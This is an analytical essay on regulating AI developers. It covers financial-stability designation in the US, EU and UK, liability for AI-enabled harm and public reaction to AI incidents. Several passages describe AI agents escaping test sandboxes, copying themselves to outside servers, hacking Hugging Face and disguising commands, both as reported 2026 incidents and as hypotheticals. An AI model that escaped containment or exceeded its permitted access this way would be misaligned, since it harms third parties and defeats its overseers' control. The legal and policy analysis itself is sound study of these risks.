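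Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, raised the same problem in an August 2026 letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bankers. InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026) reports that he warned that an incident at a shared supplier could hit many firms at once, and asked firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for this. His main concern was AI-assisted cyberattacks, but the same dependence on a few suppliers would spread an accidental failure just as widely.

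### Three ways to designate a company

A company designated **systemically important** gets closer supervision because its failure would damage many others. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each have such a designation, and the American one is the least suited to an AI developer.

#### The United States

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the bank regulators. By a two-thirds vote that must include the Secretary, the council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. A company qualifies only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets. A developer that sells models to banks is a software company, so it would not qualify however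 many banks relied on it.

The council can also designate payment and clearing systems, and it designated eight in 2012. An AI developer could be designated this way only if it ran such a system itself.

Even for financial companies, the power to designate nonbanks has fallen out of use. The council designated four: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016, and GE Capital sold most of its business to get its own removed. The council lifted the last of the four designations in 2018 and has not designated another nonbank since.

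The Financial Stability Oversight Council's latest proposal would make new designations harder. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, the council would designate a company only if market-wide rules for an activity could not address the risk. It would weigh the costs and benefits first. It would also suggest steps to remove the threat and give the company time to take them, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026). The council was still working on the final version in July, when it also heard a presentation from its AI working group and a report on four roundtables with industry (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). Its September meeting covered household finances, fraud and the council's budget,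 and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) does not mention designating any company.

An activities-based approach could suit AI quite well in principle. The council might recommend that regulators set common standards for every bank that uses a model to approve payments. The banks would then have to get the necessary evidence from their suppliers, and the rules would affect developers through their contracts.

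#### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate technology suppliers as critical, whether or not they are financial companies. The authorities consider how many important institutions use a supplier, whether those institutions need it for essential functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

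A designated supplier must answer requests for information and accept inspections, or face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The authorities can also recommend changes, but they can't directly fine a supplier for rejecting them. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using the supplier. A supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year, or European financial firms may no longer use it.

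In November 2025 the authorities named 19 suppliers, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and IBM, but none that mainly develops AI models. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expects an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later".

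#### The United Kingdom

Britain's equivalent is the **critical third party**, a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The Treasury designates each one by regulation under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). It usually acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators, and it can also remove a designation. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee designated suppliers.

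The regulators can write rules for these companies. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) lists duties that include scenario tests, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. The regulators cannot fine a supplier, but they can censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

The first four designations covered the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to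 financial system*, 2026). By early December the government had designated cloud companies but no stand-alone AI developer.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Nonbank financial companies; payment and clearing systems | Technology suppliers to finance | Suppliers of important services to finance |
| Who decides | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
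| Designated by early December 2026 | No nonbank company; eight payment and clearing systems | 19 | 9 |
| Stand-alone AI developers | None | None | None |

The answer is less clear for companies that do more than develop models. Google trains Gemini, and its cloud business is on both European lists. Many banks also reach other developers' models through Amazon or Microsoft. But according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026), British oversight covers only the services that are systemic for finance, and HM Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, describes the four companies as cloud providers. If a faulty version of Claude reached banks through Amazon's cloud, regulators could ask Amazon how it had tested and delivered the service, but they would have no direct power to question Anthropic about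 the model's training.

### Would designation restrain a developer or protect it?

Designation could restrain a developer partly by giving regulators more information. At present a bank regulator learns about a fault from whichever bank reports it. A designated developer would have to report serious incidents itself and show regulators its tests and recovery plans, so they could see if ten banks had the same problem. The developer would therefore give up some control over inspection. The EU could also threaten to tell banks to stop using the developer, which would give a company that earns a lot from finance a strong reason to follow the EU's recommendations.

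Designation would be a narrow restraint because it covers only the reliability of a service to financial firms. It wouldn't allow European regulators to stop a training run or block a release, and a developer could comply while selling a model that helps criminals. Regulators could not guarantee reliability either. On 20 October 2026, three months after Britain designated Google Cloud, a fault at one of its data centres, in London, took down most of Revolut's services, including card payments (The Business Times' *Google Cloud services down in UK*). One outage so soon after designation is a poor test of the regime, since the new duties take time to have any effect.

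There are also good reasons to think designation would strengthen the largest developers. Regular meetings with central banks give a company standing. A small competitor would find the reports and tests expensive, though it would have to pay for them only if enough banks came to depend on it. Bank purchasing departments might take the status as a sign of quality, although the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) points out that designation is not the same as authorisation. A government may also find it awkward to let a company fail after calling it critical.

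Andries told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the EU's regime, and DORA allows a supplier to request designation. MetLife and GE Capital, by contrast, worked hard to escape the American version, which brought Federal Reserve supervision and the prospect of tougher capital rules. Companies seldom ask for oversight that they expect to hurt them, so the AI companies' interest suggests that they don't expect the EU's regime to do so. But Andries runs the regime and has an interest in making it look attractive, and the companies might prefer one set of official inspections to separate questions from hundreds of banks.

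Designation may entrench a large AI developer, but most of the developer's power would come from banks' dependence on it, which must exist before it can be designated. Refusing to designate it would leave that power in place without any inspection. British and European regulators also hold financial firms responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank that relied entirely on one designated developer would still have to explain how it would operate without that developer. On balance, designation looks like a fair exchange for a large developer, which would give up some secrecy and gain some influence, but it would do little to help a new competitor catch up.

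Regulators might nevertheless make the problem worse by asking for faster patching. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, which would shorten the time attackers have to use a flaw. But if hurried patches did cause some of the November outages, a common deadline could also lead many banks to install the same faulty patch in the same week.

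Designation could also conflict with efforts to control a dangerous model. Suppose that in 2028 a designated developer supplies the payment-screening model for ten European banks. On a Friday, the company finds that agents running on the same model have been copying themselves to outside servers. Its safety staff want to switch the model off everywhere. The financial regulators want payments to keep moving until the banks can change to a backup, which may take the weekend. DORA would not let the regulators order the developer to keep the model running, but the company would know that a shutdown would cause the disruption its recovery plans were meant to prevent. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, but a developer whose model the banking system needed would have a strong argument for asking Commerce to wait.

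## Legal liability: intervening criminals and defective products

People harmed by that developer's decision to shut its model down or keep it running might sue. In the United States, courts would decide most of their claims under **tort law**, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. Judges in each state have built up these rules case by case. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and lawyers, summarises them in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

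In a **negligence** claim, the victim must prove that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions (the breach), and caused the harm through that failure. In a **product liability** claim, the victim must prove that a defect in a product caused the harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, suggested in October 2026 that traditional rules like these were the place to start with AI agents. He said lawyers would target the company rather than the model (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

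### A crime between the company and the harm

An **intervening criminal act** is a third party's crime that comes between a company's conduct and the harm. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the crime usually relieves the company of liability, even if its carelessness gave the criminal an opportunity. It does not if the company realised, or should have realised, that it was creating such an opportunity and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, a crime also does not relieve the company if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct careless, so a security firm that leaves a jeweller's vault open can still be liable for a burglary.

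Section 34 of the newer Restatement (Third) reduces this to one question, whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the company's conduct wrongful.

These tests are harder on frontier developers than they first appear. A developer's safety framework usually names cyberattacks and biological attacks as dangers its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a victim's lawyer would show that conclusion to the jury. The developer could reply that it foresaw misuse in general but had no reason to suspect this customer.

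The victim must also show that the harm probably would not have happened without the model. Some courts accept statistics as proof if the defendant's conduct more than doubled the risk, because the conduct then caused more than half of the harms. Hong and colleagues' estimate for AI models was only 1.42 times, so a victim relying on their trial alone would lose. Chat records showing that the attacker was stuck until the model solved his problem would be much better evidence.

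#### Gun makers and social media

Shooting victims have long argued that gun makers should foresee crimes. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court held that the makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the connection was too remote. Congress blocked most such suits in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The Act still allows claims over defective guns, but if a deliberate criminal act caused the gun to fire, courts must treat that act as the only legal cause of the harm.

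The Act also has an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico tried to use it against Smith & Wesson and other companies, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the attempt in June 2025. Mexico argued that the makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers, but the Court held that this did not amount to helping the dealers commit crimes.

AI developers have no equivalent of the 2005 Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Gun makers sought that statute even though courts often sided with them, which suggests that the common law alone gave them less protection than they wanted.

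Social media companies won a similar case in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by hosting its content and recommending it to users. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and the family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. A developer that sells everyone the same model could make a similar argument.

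But Taamneh protects AI developers less than it appears to, because the Court was interpreting a federal law on aiding terrorism and did not decide what counts as negligence. The case also involved platforms hosting posts that terrorists had written, whereas a developer's own model generates its answers. For the same reason, a developer might be unable to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content.

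### When the product is at fault

A **product defect** is a flaw in design, manufacture or warning that makes the maker liable for the resulting harm. The Restatement (Third) on product liability treats the three differently:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the item departs from its intended design. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product unsafe.
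- **Warning defect:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced foreseeable risks.

Bad behavior in an AI model usually appears in every copy, so most product liability claims would allege a defective design or inadequate warnings rather than a manufacturing defect. Courts judge those claims by what a reasonable company would have done, which makes them much closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests.

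A victim must first show that the model is a product. The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property sold commercially, though other things can qualify if people buy and use them in a similar way. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because it held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

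The best-known AI ruling came in May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, killed himself. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and other judges are free to reject it. Whether an AI system qualifies as a product is still an open question in Keith's report of the October panel.

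A claim that a model was defectively designed can also involve a crime. Unless the model fails by itself, like the payment model that misreads a date format, the developer can try to blame a third party. Even when there is no third party to blame, most courts do not allow tort claims for purely financial losses, so a bank that lost only money would have to rely on its contract, in which the developer has probably capped its liability. Tort law therefore helps the victims of an infrastructure failure less than they might expect, unless the failure injures people or damages property.

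### Suits over violence by users

Several plaintiffs have already tried to hold AI developers responsible for a user's violence. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself in Connecticut. The estate claimed that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions about her.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The province argues that the company could have prevented the shooting by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has said it banned the shooter's account months earlier and decided then that the activity did not justify reporting it to the police.

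That decision helps the province on foreseeability, because OpenAI staff had looked at this particular person. Duty is harder to prove. In Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot company's relationship with a customer is similar enough to a therapist's relationship with a patient. If it is, companies that monitor their users closely would take on duties that less attentive competitors avoid.

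American states are also suing. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida named Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. Florida therefore blames both the company's carelessness and the product's design.

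By November, at least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Their claims include that ChatGPT coaches people to hurt or kill others. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

These suits count against the idea that only the criminal is to blame. However, most of them allege that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person. A competent criminal who tricks a model into helping him looks much more like the only person responsible for the harm.

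### One smelter, two lawsuits

Electric current keeps the metal in an aluminium smelter molten. Suppose malicious code cuts the current for six hours and the metal freezes in its pots. The damage comes to $100 million, made up of $70 million in ruined equipment, $22 million in lost production during repairs, and $8 million that the smelter's customers lose by buying metal elsewhere.

In the first version, a former contractor with a grudge jailbreaks a commercial model, which writes the code. In the second, a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent leaves its sandbox, reaches the smelter's network and runs the same code. In both versions, the smelter sues the developer under California law. The smelter's customers probably can't recover their $8 million because their losses are purely financial, which would leave at most $92 million at stake.

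**Duty.** A company must take reasonable care in its own activities. Under section 315 of the Restatement (Second), it usually has no duty to control other people unless it has a special relationship with them or with the victim. The developer would argue that the attack was the contractor's activity, which it only failed to prevent. The smelter would answer that building and selling a model that writes attack code is the developer's own activity. In the escaped agent's case, the developer could not blame anyone else's conduct, so a court would probably find a duty easily.

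Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 and courts still cite, a company breaches its duty of care if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the loss (*L*).

Suppose a stricter filter on the commercial model would cost $30 million a year in lost business and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million harm by five percentage points. The filter would prevent $5 million in expected harm a year, so leaving it out is reasonable. Removing the test sandbox's last connection to the internet might cost $500,000 and cut the risk by the same amount, so leaving it connected would be careless. These figures are invented, and a filter would also prevent other harms, which could justify its cost. Still, safeguards on a test burden only the developer, rather than every honest customer as safeguards on a product do.

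**Causation.** The contractor might have found the code elsewhere, so the smelter would have to prove that he needed the model. His crime is also an intervening act, so the smelter would have to prove that the developer should have foreseen an attack like his. In the escaped agent's case, the logs would probably settle both questions if they are reliable.

The developer would argue that the contractor broke its terms of use. Those terms help to show that the developer tried to prevent misuse, but they do not bind the smelter. In the agent's case, the developer could not argue in California that the AI acted by itself, because section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The developer can still offer evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm, though this would be difficult to show after July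 2026.

In both cases it could also blame the smelter. If the jury found the smelter 20 percent at fault for leaving a default password in place, the award would fall to $73.6 million.

The award would be the same in both suits, because California can make one defendant pay all of a victim's financial losses even if the jury assigns it only a small share of the fault. The contractor has no money, so a developer found 10 percent responsible could owe the full $73.6 million. The suits differ in the smelter's chance of winning. If the lawyers put that chance at 15 percent against the contractor's supplier and 80 percent against the agent's developer, the suits might settle for about $11 million and $59 million, respectively.

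The escaped agent is a poor fit for strict product liability because that rule applies to sellers, and the developer never sold the agent. The smelter could try the separate rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. The smelter would have to persuade a judge that hacking tests remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has asked Congress to settle the question. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he urged senators on 30 September to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

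### Why hacking law fits an escaped agent badly

The two versions would differ just as much for prosecutors, but in the opposite direction. Offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, depend on what a person knew or intended.

| Offence | Human hacker | Developer whose agent escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and taking information | Clear case | Nobody at the company intended the entry |
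| Entering a computer in order to defraud | Depends on the scheme | Nobody intended a fraud |
| Knowingly sending code in order to cause damage | Clear case if he wanted damage | Nobody knowingly sent it |
| Intentionally entering without authorisation and recklessly causing damage | Covers damage he did not plan | The company may have been reckless, but the entry must still be intentional |

Ohm told the senators that if the reports on the July breach said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution is effective because American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees do for it on the job, and a court can attribute an employee's intentions to the company. An AI agent is not a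 person in law, and if no human at the company intended the attack, prosecutors have no intention to attribute. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) also notes that a rogue agent need not act with malice and may simply pursue its goal by methods that nobody authorised.

Ohm acknowledged that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current Act. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

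Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more hopeful about the recklessness offence. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software and leaves it a route to the internet. They cite two cases. In United States v. Morris (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread much further than he expected. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a court let car owners sue over a damaging remote update.

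Neither case quite solves the problem. Morris released his program so that it would enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to its customers' cars, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox meant to keep them out of everyone else's machines. The Act's provision for private lawsuits also excludes claims of negligent software design, which is close to what a victim of an escaped agent would allege.

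Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, replied to Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could plausibly say it didn't know they might. However, knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers, and courts usually treat general knowledge of a danger as recklessness or negligence. Kajunju's argument would be decisive in a civil suit like the smelter's, but in a prosecution it would probably work only if staff had seen an intrusion under way and let it continue.

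Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to relax a safeguard, since a careful analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But in a negligence suit, the same record would show that the company foresaw the danger. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would reduce this problem by making developers liable if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and lacked reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

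#### A suit without the victim

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, therefore sued OpenAI on 29 September. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought it important that somebody sue.

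LASST relies on California's hacking law, which it enforces through the state's Unfair Competition Law. It seeks an injunction but no damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes two obstacles and how LASST hopes to overcome them.

LASST was not hacked, so it must show an injury of its own. It points to dozens of hours that its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue under this law after diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. LASST must also prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers. It cites section 1714.46, but that section only removes a defence and does not clearly relieve a plaintiff of proving what the company knew. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

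### California v. OpenAI

The state can sue more freely because it does not have to show that it lost anything. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has ruled on his allegations.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company told the public the tests were strictly controlled while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

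Bonta makes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

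MLex (2026) reports that some observers think consumer-protection law may not fit internal tests of models that are not for sale. Bonta appears to be trying to avoid that objection by focusing on what OpenAI told the public, since customers may have relied on the company's assurances.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply public nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a handful of organisations rather than a whole community.

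The state responds that the breach was part of a pattern, citing more than 80 losses of control during testing that OpenAI allegedly admitted, only 27 of which the company had made public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

The allegation about 20 September may be more damaging. By then OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the state can prove this, OpenAI could hardly claim not to have known what its agents might do.

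#### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count far more violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

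The injunction matters more for control over frontier AI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could then decide how OpenAI tests its models and punish the company for disobeying, a power that no federal agency has clearly used. Florida went further in late September, when it asked a court for a temporary injunction to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

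OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The complaint about unfair treatment has some force, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. But using it as a legal defence could hurt OpenAI, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless, and OpenAI should have foreseen a problem that every laboratory has identified.

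The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. When the attorney general served a subpoena in the autumn, OpenAI promised to give him information. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state now says it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question employees under oath, so the case could reveal what OpenAI's staff knew even if the nuisance claim fails.

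California had economic reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The suit suggests that a developer's economic importance does not reliably protect it after an accident. Bonta also sued under laws that apply to every business in the state, so his case might survive a federal statute that displaced only state AI rules.

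## How the public reacts to attacks and to accidents

Rob Bonta is elected, like most state attorneys general, and jurors would decide a case like the smelter's, so public opinion can affect what happens to a developer after an incident. Psychologists have studied how people respond to deliberate harm, to frightening technologies and to products that injure the people they are meant to protect. Most of that work predates today's AI models, so applying it to them involves some guesswork.

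### Intention, dread and betrayal

People tend to think a harm is worse if somebody meant it. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had participants read about a chief executive whose investment cost his employees money. Those who read that he caused the loss on purpose thought it hurt the employees more than those who read that he made a mistake, although the loss was the same. In another experiment, participants saw the dollar costs of an event, which added up to about $2,900, and estimated the total. Those who believed the harm was accidental guessed about $2,800 on average, and those who believed it was deliberate guessed about $5,100.

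In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman found that people judge whether an act was wrong mostly by what the person intended or believed, but decide on punishment partly by whether the person caused harm. An accident can therefore bring punishment even when everyone agrees that nobody wanted it. People may also be harder on machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues found that when people and machines did the same things, participants tended to judge the people by their intentions and the machines by the outcome.

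Paul Slovic's work concerns what people fear. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how laypeople rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Most of the differences came down to two factors:

- **Dread** is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hurt.
- **Unknown risk** is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

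Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. He also argued that a small accident can have large effects if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff studied betrayal, in which something meant to protect people causes the harm it should prevent. Participants wanted harsher punishment for a betrayal than for the same act by someone with no duty to protect. They also chose between two air bags. One left a 2 percent chance of dying in a serious crash. The other cut that to 1 percent but added a 0.01 percent chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most chose the first, although its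 total risk of death was almost twice as high.

### What this predicts for AI

Two imagined incidents each kill forty people. In one, a man grows a pathogen with a model's advice. In the other, an agent overrides a ventilator lock to save electricity.

| Research | Pathogen attack | Ventilator accident |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The harm seems larger, and anger goes to the poisoner | The harm seems smaller, unless people think the agent meant it |
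| Dread and unknown risk | Strong demand for regulation of AI | Equally strong demand, or stronger because nobody controlled the agent |
| Betrayal | Limited anger at the developer, whose safeguards failed but did not do the killing | Severe anger, especially if the developer had promised safety |

Research on intention and betrayal supports the argument that the kind of incident determines who gets blamed, but research on dread is evidence against it, because an engineered virus and a runaway AI agent both seem uncontrollable, new and potentially catastrophic. People might blame the attacker for the deaths and still want the government to restrict the AI model the attacker used.

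The predictions for accidents also conflict. If people see the agent as a faulty appliance, they should react less strongly because it had no intent. But agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face make plans, give one another orders and sometimes disguise their commands, so people may well attribute intentions to them and see the accident as a deliberate attack by the developer's own product.

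Fear of betrayal could lead people to reject safer defences. Suppose a hospital's security software leaves a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack that stops surgery, and an AI agent would cut that to 1 percent but carry a 0.01 percent chance of shutting down the operating theatres itself. Going by the air-bag results, many patients would prefer the old software.

No published survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the cause of an AI incident while holding the damage constant. If 50 percent of people who read about an attack wanted the government to withdraw the model, compared with 60 percent of those who read about an accident, a study with about 385 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Three groups, one for each kind of incident, would need roughly 1,150 people. The study would be cheap, since that is the size of an ordinary national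 poll.

### Polls before and after July 2026

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is polling from before and after the breach of Hugging Face. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. The share was 59 percent in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 63 percent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). It was 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

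Two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, the figure was 64 percent, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The poll surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points.

These numbers show no jump, but the questions differed. Pew recorded 16 percent as "not sure". Excluding them raises its "too quickly" share to 75 percent, compared with an equivalent AP-NORC figure of 65 percent. That gap is not good evidence that the breach made people calmer, because it could come from the wording and the way each pollster recruits its sample.

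The public had been growing more concerned about AI for years before the breach. Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 22–28 June, which ended two weeks before the breach. It found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Opinion may have changed after the breach, because YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in a poll of 18–21 September. By then, however, people had also heard the heads of AI companies call for a slowdown.

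#### Attackers or machines

Americans seem to fear attackers somewhat more than models acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September poll, reports that most people worried that models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using AI to do harm. The poll took place two months after an accident, and there had been no comparable attack. Its wording probably affected the answers, since a model that acts "to harm people" sounds hostile, whereas OpenAI's agents in the accident were trying to work out how a test was scored.

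The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 percent of respondents to an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems", more than for any other danger the poll asked about. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction. The hacking question could describe either a criminal using a chatbot or an AI agent acting outside human control, so the result doesn't show whether people feared misuse or loss of control.

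#### Safety rules and trust

Support for safety rules is high and mostly bipartisan. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. That figure closely matches a Gallup result from spring 2025, so the support may predate all the incidents.

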